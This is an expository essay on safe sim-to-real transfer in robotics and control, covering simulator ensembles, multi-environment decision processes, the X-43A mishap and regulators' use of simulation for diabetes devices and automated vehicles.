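The first two steps use only simulation, and they cancel out the overall level of disagreement. If the simulators' variance falls by a factor of 400, as it did when the car's designer measured the road, the rule makes λ about 400 times as large, and the average penalty stays the same. Disagreement therefore determines where the policy is cautious, but its overall level of caution comes from a rule of thumb and then from the real robot.

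The third step seems to breach the zero-shot condition, but As and colleagues reply that if the initial λ is large enough, "the very first deployment of SPiDR is safe", and the later runs are only for improving performance. They add that a designer can find a large enough value from prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. On the race car, they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the smallest satisfied the constraint and performed well.

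The reply is sound where its assumptions hold, but the linking assumption is now that λ is "large enough". A designer who knows how faithful the simulator is already has the information that disagreement was supposed to supply. If λ is too small, a designer without that knowledge will find out only when the real robot exceeds its budget. For the gently braking car, no value of λ is large enough.

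### Errors that models share

Researchers have tested disagreement more directly in learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to act as simulators. They typically train several networks on similar data and compare their predictions. *Biased Dreams* (2026) explains that agreement is usually taken to mean that the networks approximate the real dynamics well, provided they have enough capacity to represent those dynamics.

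*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) examined what happens when that condition fails. Three networks predicted how a T-shaped block moves when a round pusher touches it. The researchers then changed the environment partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change.

| Change | Effect on prediction error | Effect on disagreement |
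|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs with a slippery floor. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the networks not using how the block responded to earlier pushes, which would show a change in friction. They expect that adding more varied networks would not help, because none would represent the change.

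Under normal conditions, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.678 on data like that from the task's own policy, but on data from random behaviour it was 0.027, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Even where disagreement is useful for ranking predictions by their error, its scale can be wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot world model on predictions 100 steps ahead. With independently trained networks, the true result fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 15% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. Networks that shared some of their layers were about twice as overconfident. A safety margin has to cover the error itself, so the scale must be right.

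These networks learned from data, whereas SPiDR's simulators come from equations with different parameters, so the numbers do not apply to SPiDR. The reason for the failure still applies, because a brake delay missing from every simulator is like a change that no network represents.

Using simulators from different developers should reduce shared errors. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such simulators "digital siblings". They ran three lane-keeping systems, each in two versions, on the same roads in two driving simulators, and multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators. They compared the result with failures in a third simulator, modelled on a real 1:16-scale car. In four of the six cases, the combined probability correlated better with those failures than either sibling's probability did. The combined correlations ranged from 0.42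 to 0.71.

Multiplying the simulators' failure scores suits a team that can run only a few physical tests and wants to use them on likely faults. It is the wrong rule for a safety guarantee, because a road that always causes a failure in one simulator and never in the other scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a cautious designer would count that road as a failure.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in two simulators at once. They called a failure valid if it recurred in simulators that the search had not used. On average, 70% of failures were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator. But the rate varied widely among the three systems tested. For one pair of simulators, it was about 98% for two systems and 26% for the third.

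"Valid" here means that another simulator agrees, since the study involved no real car. Agreement about a failure is also easier to trust than agreement about safety. A car that leaves the road in three different simulators probably has a fault, but one that stays on the road in all three may do so only because they all leave out whatever would push it off.

The simulators' level of detail matters as well as their number. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, compared fast driving simulators with detailed ones. In an emergency-braking test, the car receives the exact positions of obstacles in the fast simulator but has to detect them with a simulated laser scanner in the detailed one. The fast simulator may therefore miss failures that depend on realistic perception or physics, and the researchers consider missed failures more serious than false alarms. Their program learns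 which tests are likely to give the same result in both kinds of simulator, and uses the detailed one for the rest. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in detailed simulation as testing with the detailed simulators alone. The reference was again a simulator, so a real failure that both kinds of simulator missed would have counted as agreement.

Climate scientists have studied shared errors for longer, with dozens of models and a real climate to compare them with. A 2018 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, explains that agreement between research groups is a common reason for trusting a result, but warns that even models with separate histories may agree only because they share a false assumption. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, note that groups share literature, ideas, evaluation data and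 even code, so models with different names may have similar biases. Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, found similar errors among models with related atmospheric components. *Model spread and progress in climate modelling* (Jebeile and Barberousse, 2021) reports that the spread of model results has not narrowed over successive international assessments, although the models have clearly improved, and gives independence a higher priority than narrowing the spread.

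### An experiment that would settle the point

The braking example shows that disagreement among simulators does not always reveal their distance from reality, but none of these studies measured how often it does for real machines. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls for benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical ones, report every combination of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. A test of whether disagreement reveals distance could use the same design.

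1. One team builds the simulators, trains the policies and fixes λ by a written rule, without any real data.
2. Another team, which has not seen the simulators, prepares the real machines. It leaves some in normal condition and gives others late brakes, worn tyres or a shifted load.
3. Each policy runs on each machine, with soft obstacles so that failures do little damage. The teams record the simulators' disagreement at every step and how far the machine's next state was from their predictions.
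4. They compare the total penalty with the difference between real and simulated cost, and count the machines that exceeded the budget although the penalised policy had passed in simulation.

The second team must not know about the faults, because a designer who knew about one would probably add it to the simulators. The results on faulty machines matter most, since success on normal ones could come from simulators that were already accurate. The teams should also train policies with a uniform margin that reduces reward by the same amount. If those policies are just as safe, the benefit comes from caution in general rather than from using disagreement.

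If the penalty covered the gap on nearly all machines, including those with hidden faults, designers would have good reason to use it on similar machines. If 299 machines were drawn at random and none went over budget, designers could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the whole population would do so, but that confidence would rest on measurements of real machines.

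## Does a larger family force a more cautious policy?

A designer who doubts that agreement among simulators proves much can add more simulators. Whether this makes the policy more cautious depends on whether the new simulators widen the range of dynamics the family covers or fill gaps within that range.

If a policy must be safe in every simulator, adding simulators to the family can only remove policies from the allowed set. Let Π(U) be the set of policies that satisfy C(π, p) ≤ d for every p in the family U. If U′ contains all of U and more, every policy in Π(U′) also satisfies the constraint for every p in U, so Π(U′) is a subset of Π(U).

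Suppose fog hides the barrier until the car is 11 m away. If the brakes act at once, the car can stop in time from any speed up to √(22μg). On a road with friction 0.6, that is 11.4 m/s. The designer doesn't know the friction, so the limit depends on the most slippery road in the family.

A denser family of simulators allows a less cautious policy, because the extra simulators shrink the margin needed for the roads between them. The table applies the earlier covering argument to the car in fog.

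| Friction range | Equally spaced simulators | Highest speed that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 1 | 8.3 m/s |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 5 | 9.2 m/s |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 50 | 9.3 m/s |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | unlimited | 6.6 m/s |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | unlimited | 4.6 m/s |

Adding simulators within the same friction range raises the car's speed towards 9.3 m/s, the maximum safe speed on a road with friction 0.4. Vignola and colleagues likewise require enough random draws to cover the range densely. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.1 halves the car's speed. If the real friction is 0.6, the car then drives at only 41% of the safe speed.

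If the constraint is on the average cost, however, a larger family can allow a less cautious policy, because easy simulators can offset a failure in a hard one. From 10 m/s, the mean stopping distance over two simulators with friction 0.4 and 0.5 is 11.5 m, so a plan to start braking 11 m before the barrier violates the constraint. Adding simulators with friction 0.7 and 0.9 lowers the mean to 9.0 m, and the same plan then satisfies the constraint, even though the car still crashes at friction 0.4.

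### When no safe policy remains

If the car must enter the fog at 10 m/s and friction is below 0.46, it hits the barrier even if it brakes fully as soon as the barrier is visible. Adding one simulator with friction 0.4 therefore leaves no safe policy. If the car may slow down before the fog, some policy is safe at any friction above zero, though it may be too slow to be useful.

A family can also have no safe policy because its members make conflicting demands. Suppose a machine's distance x from its target follows

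xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + buₜ,

where u is the motor command and b is the motor's strength, either 1 or 5. The controller uses the rule u = −kx. The weak motor needs k between 0.5 and 2.5 to bring the machine to its target, and the strong one needs k between 0.1 and 0.5. Each motor is easy to control, but no value of k works for both.

A rule that also uses the previous state solves the problem. The rule uₜ = −0.5xₜ − 0.1xₜ₋₁ gives xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1xₜ₋₁ with the weak motor and xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁ with the strong one, so x shrinks to zero in both cases. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies collections of linear systems where no fixed linear rule based on the current state stabilises every system, but a rule that also uses recent measurements does. It proves that a standard training method converges for rules of this kind.

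A designer may therefore find no safe policy only because they searched among policies without memory. A policy with memory can also identify which simulator matches the machine it is controlling.

### One policy for a list of possible environments

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model of this situation. It has one set of states, one set of actions and a finite list of possible dynamics. One item on the list is real and stays fixed throughout the run, but nothing tells the controller which. The aim is a single policy that does well whichever it is. If the task is to reach a goal or stay out of danger, the value of the problem is

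max over π of min over i of Pr(success | π, pᵢ).

Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart beforehand. A good therapy may change depending on how the patient responds. They point out that robust models which treat the uncertainty at each step as independent don't use this information, and so tend to be too pessimistic.

The car in fog can use the same idea. Suppose friction is either 0.2 or 0.6. A policy without memory must stay at 6.6 m/s. A policy with memory starts at 6.6 m/s and commands a deceleration of 4 m/s² for half a second. The car loses 2 m/s on the good road but only 1 m/s on the slippery one, which has enough grip for only half that deceleration. If the car has lost 2 m/s, it can speed up to 11.4 m/s. It can stop within 11 m at every moment, including during the test. Braking at less than 2 m/s² would not have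 distinguished the roads, because both have enough grip for it.

van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, give an abstract example with three environments and two questions. The answer to the first question separates environment 1 from the other two, and the second question separates 2 from 3. The controller then has to name the environment to reach its goal. Without asking, it can only guess. After at most two questions, it always succeeds.

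Sometimes no amount of observation can identify the environment with certainty. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a pack of 52, and the player must name it after looking at the top card and reshuffling as many times as they like. A player who keeps looking until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1, after about 230 looks on average. In the second game, the pack has one duplicate card, which the player must name. Choosing the card that has appeared most often becomes more reliable with more looks, but some chance of error always remains.

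Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, use a smaller pack to show how beliefs change. It has three cards of two types, and the player has to say which type appears twice. A player who starts with 75% confidence in type 2 becomes 86% confident after drawing a card of that type, or 60% confident after drawing type 1. The type drawn more often is the wrong answer 12% of the time after 11 draws and 0.7% of the time after 51.

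### How hard it is to find such a policy

The difficulty depends on the number of environments and on how much failure the designer accepts.

| Required success in every environment | Fixed number of environments | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 1 | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| As close to 1 as desired | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| At least a stated lower probability | NP-hard, even with two | NP-hard |

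PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and every known general method for them can take exponential time. Raskin and Sankur proved the results for two environments. Van der Vegt and colleagues proved PSPACE-completeness for reaching a goal with probability 1, and showed that the policy itself may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

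If the designer accepts no failures, the controller needs to track only which environments are still possible, not how likely each one is. Any breach of safety happens after finitely many steps, so if a breach is possible, its probability is above zero. Raskin and Sankur note that staying safe with probability 1 is therefore the same as staying safe in every possible run.

The 2025 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues settled the middle row of the table for any number of environments and gave an algorithm that approximates the best worst-case probability using doubly exponential memory. In February 2026, Bordais and Raskin reduced the memory needed to exponential, or to polynomial if the input probabilities are written in a long-hand notation. No algorithm can solve the corresponding problem for the general model of decisions with hidden information.

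Bordais and Raskin also proved that the best worst-case probability of success equals the best plan's probability of success under the least favourable starting belief about the simulators. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two bridges. The left one collapses in simulator A and the right one in simulator B, and the robot can't inspect them first. If it believes A is 90% likely, its best plan is to take the right bridge, which succeeds 90% of the time under that belief. The least favourable belief is 50% in each simulator, so the guarantee is also 50%, and the robot achieves it by tossing a coin to choose a bridge. A designer who trains on the average over a family could therefore get the worst-case guarantee by finding the least favourable weights for the simulators and using those instead of equal ones.

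### What memory can recover in domain randomization

Chen and colleagues asked how much reward a policy loses if it is trained by domain randomization and then run in the real environment without further training. They assume that the family is a set of M simulators, one of which exactly matches the real environment. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average reward over the M simulators. The loss is how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

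The proof for a finite family compares the trained policy with one that first identifies the environment and then acts well in it. Suppose the identifying policy loses at most G in every simulator. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most G, and its losses over all M simulators add up to at most MG. No loss is negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most MG. A larger family weakens the bound by increasing M, and may also raise G because there are more simulators to tell apart.

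Chen and colleagues show how the loss grows with the number of steps, H:

- If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows no faster than log³H.
- Without that separation, it grows no faster than about √H. The same rate holds for infinite families that vary smoothly enough.
- If a machine can reach states from which it can't return, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as possible.

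Over H = 10,000 steps, a loss of √H is 100, or 1% of the maximum reward if each step can earn up to 1. The constants could make the loss much larger. Clear differences between simulators help because the policy can identify the right one quickly. When two simulators are hard to tell apart, the policy may keep acting for the wrong one, but it then tends to lose less reward per step.

*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* extends the argument to linear systems with continuous states and incomplete measurements. Before the analysis, it also removes every simulator that violates the assumptions made about the real system, which makes the family smaller without using any real data.

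None of these theorems sets a limit on total harm, so a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while causing a great deal of damage that the reward doesn't count. A designer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but a bound of √H would still allow many collisions in a long run. The theorems also assume that the machine can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. A car that has hit a barrier can't drive back to where it was, so the assumption excludes the accidents that a safety guarantee needs to cover.

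The averaging argument gives only a weak result for harm. With 100 simulators, a policy can have an average collision probability of 1% and still be certain to collide in reality.

### Starting cautiously and relaxing with real data

In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng add a cost budget to this kind of adaptation. A neural network summarises the machine's recent experience as a short list of numbers, z, which describes the environment. The policy chooses its actions from the current state and z. After N real measurements, let ε(N) be the expected distance between the estimated z and the correct one. The real cost then satisfies

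C(π, p⋆) ≤ d + L·ε(N),

where L limits how fast the cost changes with z. The possible excess falls as real data improve the estimate. The bound assumes that the real environment lies within the distribution used for training, that it doesn't change, and that the trained policy is safe across the simulated environments.

The excess is largest at the start, when N is small. The method therefore begins with a more cautious policy, which chooses actions based on the worst part of their predicted range of costs instead of the average. If this caution lowers the cost by at least L·ε(N), the policy stays within d. As the estimate improves, the policy uses more of the range.

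Han and Feng trained policies in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 new ones, which differed from the training environments to varying degrees. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards. In the other, an automated car had to follow traffic safely and smoothly.

| Method | Robot's cost (limit 10) | Robot's reward | Car's cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one standard simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
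| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 |
| Cautious start, then adaptation | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 |

In the robot task, training on a wide family of simulators with an average constraint led to more harm than training in a single simulator. The adaptive method was the only one that met both limits, and it earned more reward than SPiDR in the robot task, where SPiDR's robot sometimes stopped altogether to avoid hazards.

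The theory proves that a safe level of caution exists once N passes some minimum, but it doesn't cover smaller families, where caution matters most. Han and Feng also estimate L, ε(N) and the effect of caution from simulations, so a designer has to trust the simulators when judging how far to trust the policy. Their test environments were simulated too.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that covers the whole learning period. The method samples simulators and keeps a subset in which any two differ by at least a chosen distance. It learns a good policy for each simulator in the subset, and one fallback policy that is safe in all of them with some slack. In the real environment, it mixes the fallback with the good policies and adjusts the mixture as measurements come in.

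A mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run, so its expected cost is a weighted average. A more cautious fallback leaves more room in the budget for untested policies, which speeds up learning. Suppose the fallback costs 4 less than the budget, and an untested policy might exceed the budget by up to 16. Using the untested policy in 20% of runs keeps the average within budget, since 0.2 × 16 = 0.8 × 4. If a wider family forces the designer to accept a fallback that costs only 1 less than the budget, the share drops to about 6% and learning slows down.

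The number of real samples needed to come within ε of the best reward grows as C/ε², where C measures the complexity of the family. When the family is small or concentrated, C can be far below the number of states times the number of actions, which determines how many samples learning from scratch takes. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in general. In a simulated grid world, their method learned faster than the alternatives and stayed safe throughout.

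The guarantee covers only expected cost. In the numerical example, one run in five follows a policy that might be far over budget. That may be acceptable if the cost is wear on a joint, but less so if it is danger to a passenger in a car. The method also requires a single policy that is safe by some margin in every possible environment. In the bridge example, no such policy exists unless the robot is allowed to refuse to cross.

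### Agents that keep every plausible model

A controller can also decide action by action, based on how likely harm is under each remaining model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives bounds for this approach. The agent starts with a weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If the true model starts with weight w⋆, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δw⋆. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as does the release test based on betting.

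Let wᵢ be the current weight of model i, and hᵢ the probability of harm that it predicts for a proposed action. When the true model's weight is at least δw⋆, the true probability of harm is at most

max over i of wᵢhᵢ / (δw⋆).

The true model is one of those in the maximum, so the bound is at least as large as that model's contribution. Suppose 100 models start with equal weight, δ is 5%, and one model predicts certain harm. The data must reduce that model's weight to one in two million to bring its contribution to the bound down to 0.1%. With 10,000 models, the weight must fall to one in 200 million.

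If each observation makes a false model less likely by about the same factor, these reductions multiply, and the larger family needs only about a third more observations to reach its threshold. Adding models therefore requires few extra observations. Models make the policy more cautious mainly when they predict harm from useful actions and safe observations can't rule them out.

The same paper gives a simpler rule, in which the agent keeps a list of plausible models and drops any whose weight falls below a threshold. If the threshold is below δw⋆, the true model stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. An action is then no more dangerous than the most pessimistic listed model predicts. At first the list contains the whole family, so the agent is as cautious as a policy that must be safe in every simulator, and it becomes less cautious only as models drop out.

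*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar idealised agent. It plans for the worst case over a set of world models, and a parameter controls the set's size. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator, which lets it learn about situations it would be too cautious to enter on its own. Its designers want it to avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, even if nobody thought to forbid them.

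Both approaches need the true model to be among the candidates. If it is missing, w⋆ is zero and the harm bound is infinite. The designer must also know a lower limit on w⋆ to set the threshold. This limit is easy to find for a list of equally weighted simulators if one assumes that the list contains the real system, but the sceptic disputes that assumption.

### A mistake before identification

The main objection to relying on identification is that the machine may do harm before it has learned anything. Until a policy takes an action whose results differ between two simulators, it has the same information in both and must behave the same way. If the first informative action is disastrous in one of them, remembering the result cannot prevent the disaster. For example, a robot that can only learn which bridge is sound by stepping onto one may fall before it can use what it learns.

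Defenders reply that many tests are milder than the task. For example, the car in fog can measure friction at 6.6 m/s, which is safe on both roads. Tangri and Calliess avoid experimenting with the new policy by collecting all the real data under a policy that is already safe. An operator can also take over at the first crossing, or an engineer can test the bridge with a weight.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019) shows that a machine can sometimes identify its real environment from the distribution of its observations, without any reward signal. In the paper's model, however, all the environments have the same rules for moving between states and differ only in the agent's observations and rewards. The method would suit a robot that has to cope with new lighting. A car couldn't use it to judge how slippery a road is unless the designer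 extended the theory to cases where appearance predicts dynamics, as the shine of ice does. The theorem also concerns reward averaged over the possible environments, not harm in any one of them.

These replies work when a safe and informative action exists. Where none does, the policy must stay cautious however much it remembers, and the width of the family permanently limits what it can do. When Han and Feng removed the cautious phase in their experiments, the robot's cost started above the limit and fell only after the robot had gathered real experience.

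Identification can also go wrong when a simulator matches the test but not the real dynamics. Suppose the car in fog has brakes that act and release 0.3 s late, on a road with friction 0.6. The half-second test slows it by 2 m/s, as the simulator with friction 0.6 predicts. The policy accepts that simulator and speeds up to 11.4 m/s. When the barrier appears, the car needs 14.4 m to stop and hits it at 6.3 m/s. Without the test, the car would have stayed at 6.6 m/s and stopped in 5.6 m, even with the late brakes.

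The caution imposed by a wide family thus gives some protection against effects that no simulator contains, and identification removes it. A more careful policy would also compare the timing of the deceleration with the prediction, find that neither simulator fits, and stay slow. But this works only if the test happens to expose the missing effect. A designer can keep part of the margin even after the data clearly favor one simulator, but this gives up some of the speed that identification was meant to recover.

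A changing environment causes a similar problem. In the model with a list of environments, the controller never has to reconsider an environment it has ruled out, which helps make the calculations feasible. But a real road can change from dry asphalt to ice within a few metres, and Han and Feng leave such changes to future work. At 11.4 m/s on a road with friction 0.2, the car needs 33 m to stop. It can drive at that speed only where the road can't have changed since the last test, and elsewhere it has to return to 6.6 m/s and test again.

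## What happened to systems released on simulation evidence

Investigators attributed the loss of a NASA aircraft to model errors similar to those in the invented example of the car with late brakes. The aircraft, the X-43A, was an unmanned research aircraft, 12 feet long, designed to fly at more than five times the speed of sound. On its first flight attempt, on 2 June 2001, a B-52 dropped it over the Pacific attached to a modified Pegasus rocket, which was supposed to accelerate it to its test speed.

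About 11.5 seconds after the drop, the rocket and aircraft began to roll from side to side, farther each time. At 13 seconds the motor that moved the rudder stalled. The fins and wing then broke off, and at 48.6 seconds safety officers destroyed what was left.

### A safety margin calculated with the wrong models

The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) traces the loss to the rocket's control system, which reacted too strongly to each roll. Before the flight, engineers had calculated the gain margin, which is how much stronger, in decibels, the controller's reactions could become before they made the rocket unstable.

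| Gain margin for roll | Decibels | Factor by which the reactions could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before the flight | 8 | 2.5 |
| Required | 6 | 2.0 |
| Recalculated with corrected models | under 2 | under 1.3 |

A required margin is meant to allow for errors in the models, but here the engineers had used the same faulty models to check that they had enough margin.

The board found several separate errors:

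- The system that moved the fins was more flexible than its model assumed.
- Someone had made a mistake in putting wind-tunnel data into the mathematical model.
- Engineers had misinterpreted other wind-tunnel results because they had too little data.
- The model left out changes that the heat shield made to the vehicle's outer shape.

Varying the flexibility of the fins would cover the first error. Few designers would think to add a simulator for a data-handling mistake, although a wide enough range of aerodynamic forces might cover it by accident. A linking assumption such as "one of the simulators is close to reality" therefore also requires that nobody has made such a mistake in all of them.

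The board also concluded that the engineers had varied the parameters of the aerodynamics, fin system and control system too little. The chapters with the detailed findings are export-controlled, so the public report doesn't give the ranges the engineers used or the ranges they should have used.

The corrected models still predicted a stable flight, though only just. The investigators reproduced the accident only when they included all the corrections and also varied the uncertain parameters. So the original simulators had used inaccurate models and too narrow a range of parameters. This explanation is convincing, but the investigators were reproducing a known accident, which is an easier test for a model than predicting one beforehand.

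The rocket's earlier record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Some of the models were based on ordinary Pegasus flights, which launch higher, where the air is thinner. At the speed of sound, a typical Pegasus experiences a dynamic pressure (the pressure due to its motion through the air) of about 300 pounds per square foot, while the X-43A's rocket experienced 650. The board calls this increase a major factor in the accident.

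*Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status*, by Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch, describes how NASA changed both the models and the rocket before the next attempt. Engineers built new, conservative models of the uncertainties and had independent teams repeat the important simulations. They also gave the fins stronger motors and removed about 3,350 pounds of propellant, which allowed a launch from the usual Pegasus altitude of 40,000 feet. The changes to the rocket and launch brought the flight closer to conditions that engineers already understood.

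### Two successful flights outside the simulated range

The X-43A flew successfully at Mach 6.8 in March 2004 and at Mach 9.6 that November. In *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis*, Baumann, Bahm and colleagues compared both flights with the simulations run beforehand. Their simulator covered the aircraft after it separated from the rocket, so it was not the simulator that had failed in 2001.

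For the first of these flights, the final analysis consisted of 1,600 simulated runs, with 286 uncertain quantities varied at random. The engineers stopped at 1,600 because the most extreme results had levelled off, and more runs were unlikely to change them. The real flight still went outside the range of all 1,600 in several ways:

- When the door in front of the engine opened, the aircraft's nose pitched up. The simulations had predicted that it would pitch down.
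- For a few seconds during the engine test, the angle at which the aircraft met the air was outside the simulated range.
- After the engine test, the nose oscillated slightly about 0.65 times a second. No simulated run had shown a sustained oscillation at that stage.
- Late in the descent, the aircraft banked about 30° to the left, perhaps because of wind or an aerodynamic effect that the model lacked.

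These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the real system is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulators. If it were, a given measurement at a given moment would have a 2 in 1,601 chance, or about 0.12%, of falling outside the range of 1,600 runs. Engineers compared many measurements over many minutes, so one or two exceptions would not be surprising. But the nose moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, which suggests that the simulator modeled the physics incorrectly. Baumann and colleagues think the likely cause was a misunderstanding of the airflow as the door opened.

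When the extremes levelled off, the engineers could conclude only that they had explored their own family of simulators thoroughly. They still couldn't tell how much of reality those simulators left out.

Before the faster flight, the engineers widened the uncertainties for the engine, and this time the effect of the opening door fell within the predicted range. But air unexpectedly began to flow through the engine after its door had closed, and there was an unexpected ignition after the fuel system vented. The wings also had to tilt further than in any simulated run to keep the nose up, and they stayed outside the simulated range until the aircraft had slowed to about Mach 5.

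None of this did serious harm, and both flights met all their objectives. Baumann and colleagues give much of the credit to the simulations, which had forced the designers to make the controller robust. The engineers had chosen cautious ranges, simulated extreme combinations more often than they expected them to occur, and tested the controller beyond those ranges. This supports adding a general margin for effects nobody has thought of, but two flights are too few to say how large that margin has to be.

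Feedback also helped, because the control surfaces could still move further to correct each disturbance. In 2001 the rudder's motor had reached its limit.

Baumann and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can give "a false sense of security" if engineers believe their ranges are conservative. The analysis tests a design against known uncertainties, but most of the surprises in 2004 were of other kinds.

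### Virtual patients in place of animals

In medicine, regulators have relied on one simulator for longer. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their blood glucose with a sensor, and an algorithm calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood glucose.

The UVA/Padova simulator lets engineers test such an algorithm on 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, researchers created the patients by drawing the model's parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator also simulates errors in the glucose sensor and the pump.

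In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms, and it later extended the acceptance to some other products. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including new forms of insulin and glucose sensors. Preclinical trials come before tests on people, so the simulator did not replace human trials.

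*Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for monitoring and controlling glucose, states that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. The simulator is still useful for quickly testing extreme situations and discarding poor algorithms, because it can simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds.

If the 300 simulated patients were independent draws from the real population, an algorithm that was safe for all of them would, with 95% confidence, be unsafe for at most 1% of people. For children alone, safe results for all 100 would give a bound of 3%. Both bounds also require the simulator to be right about whether the algorithm is safe for each patient, and the early versions had errors that all the patients shared.

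*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. This is an error in the dangerous direction, because an algorithm that gives too much insulin can look safer than it is. In 2013, the developers made three changes:

1. They changed how strongly insulin acts when glucose is already low.
2. They added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far.
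3. They adjusted the rules for calculating each patient's insulin doses, so that glucose levels after meals were more realistic.

More virtual patients of the 2008 kind would not have revealed the problem, because all of them would have lacked the same hormone response.

Members of the simulator's development team then validated the 2013 version against recorded data. But *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in both early versions, the same meal produced the same rise in glucose at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. The 2017 version added this variation, and its daily glucose curves closely matched recordings from real patients.

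The 2013 version could pass its validation without this effect because the simulator was then meant for single meals. A comparison with real data supports using a simulator only under the conditions the data cover. Even the good match in 2017 is stronger evidence about ordinary days than about rare, severe lows, which matter most for safety.

The FDA's decision was nevertheless reasonable. The simulator replaced tests on animals, which are also imperfect models of human patients, so it only had to be an adequate substitute for those tests. An unsafe algorithm that passed in the simulator would next go into a human trial, where researchers could look for harm before the product reached the public.

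### What regulators ask of a simulation

The FDA's final guidance from November 2023, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, follows the same reasoning. A manufacturer first states what decision the model will inform and how it will use the model. The amount of evidence needed then depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision are. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not models learned from data.

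Under this approach, a simulator's credibility depends on what it is used for, so the FDA could accept the 300 virtual patients as a step before human trials but reject them as the only evidence for selling a device.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allowed manufacturers to use virtual tests as evidence if they showed that their simulation tools were credible. This included validating the tools against physical tests, and approval still required tests of the real vehicle.

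Both sets of rules therefore come closest to the view that guarantees need real measurements and that simulation reduces how many are needed. Neither allows a zero-shot guarantee, and both still depend on a linking assumption for the situations that nobody tested physically.

### Language-model agents and their tools

Developers now also use simulation to test language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The simulation may imitate an office's files, messages and databases. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers treat these agents' failures in real use as new, although robotics already has concepts that describe them. They sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap by the parts of a Markov decision process.

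| Part | Example with a robot | Example with a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | noisy or delayed sensors | typing errors, or requests in another language |
| Action | motors that respond late | several tools with the same or similar names |
| Transition | inaccurate physics | a tool that times out or returns half an answer |
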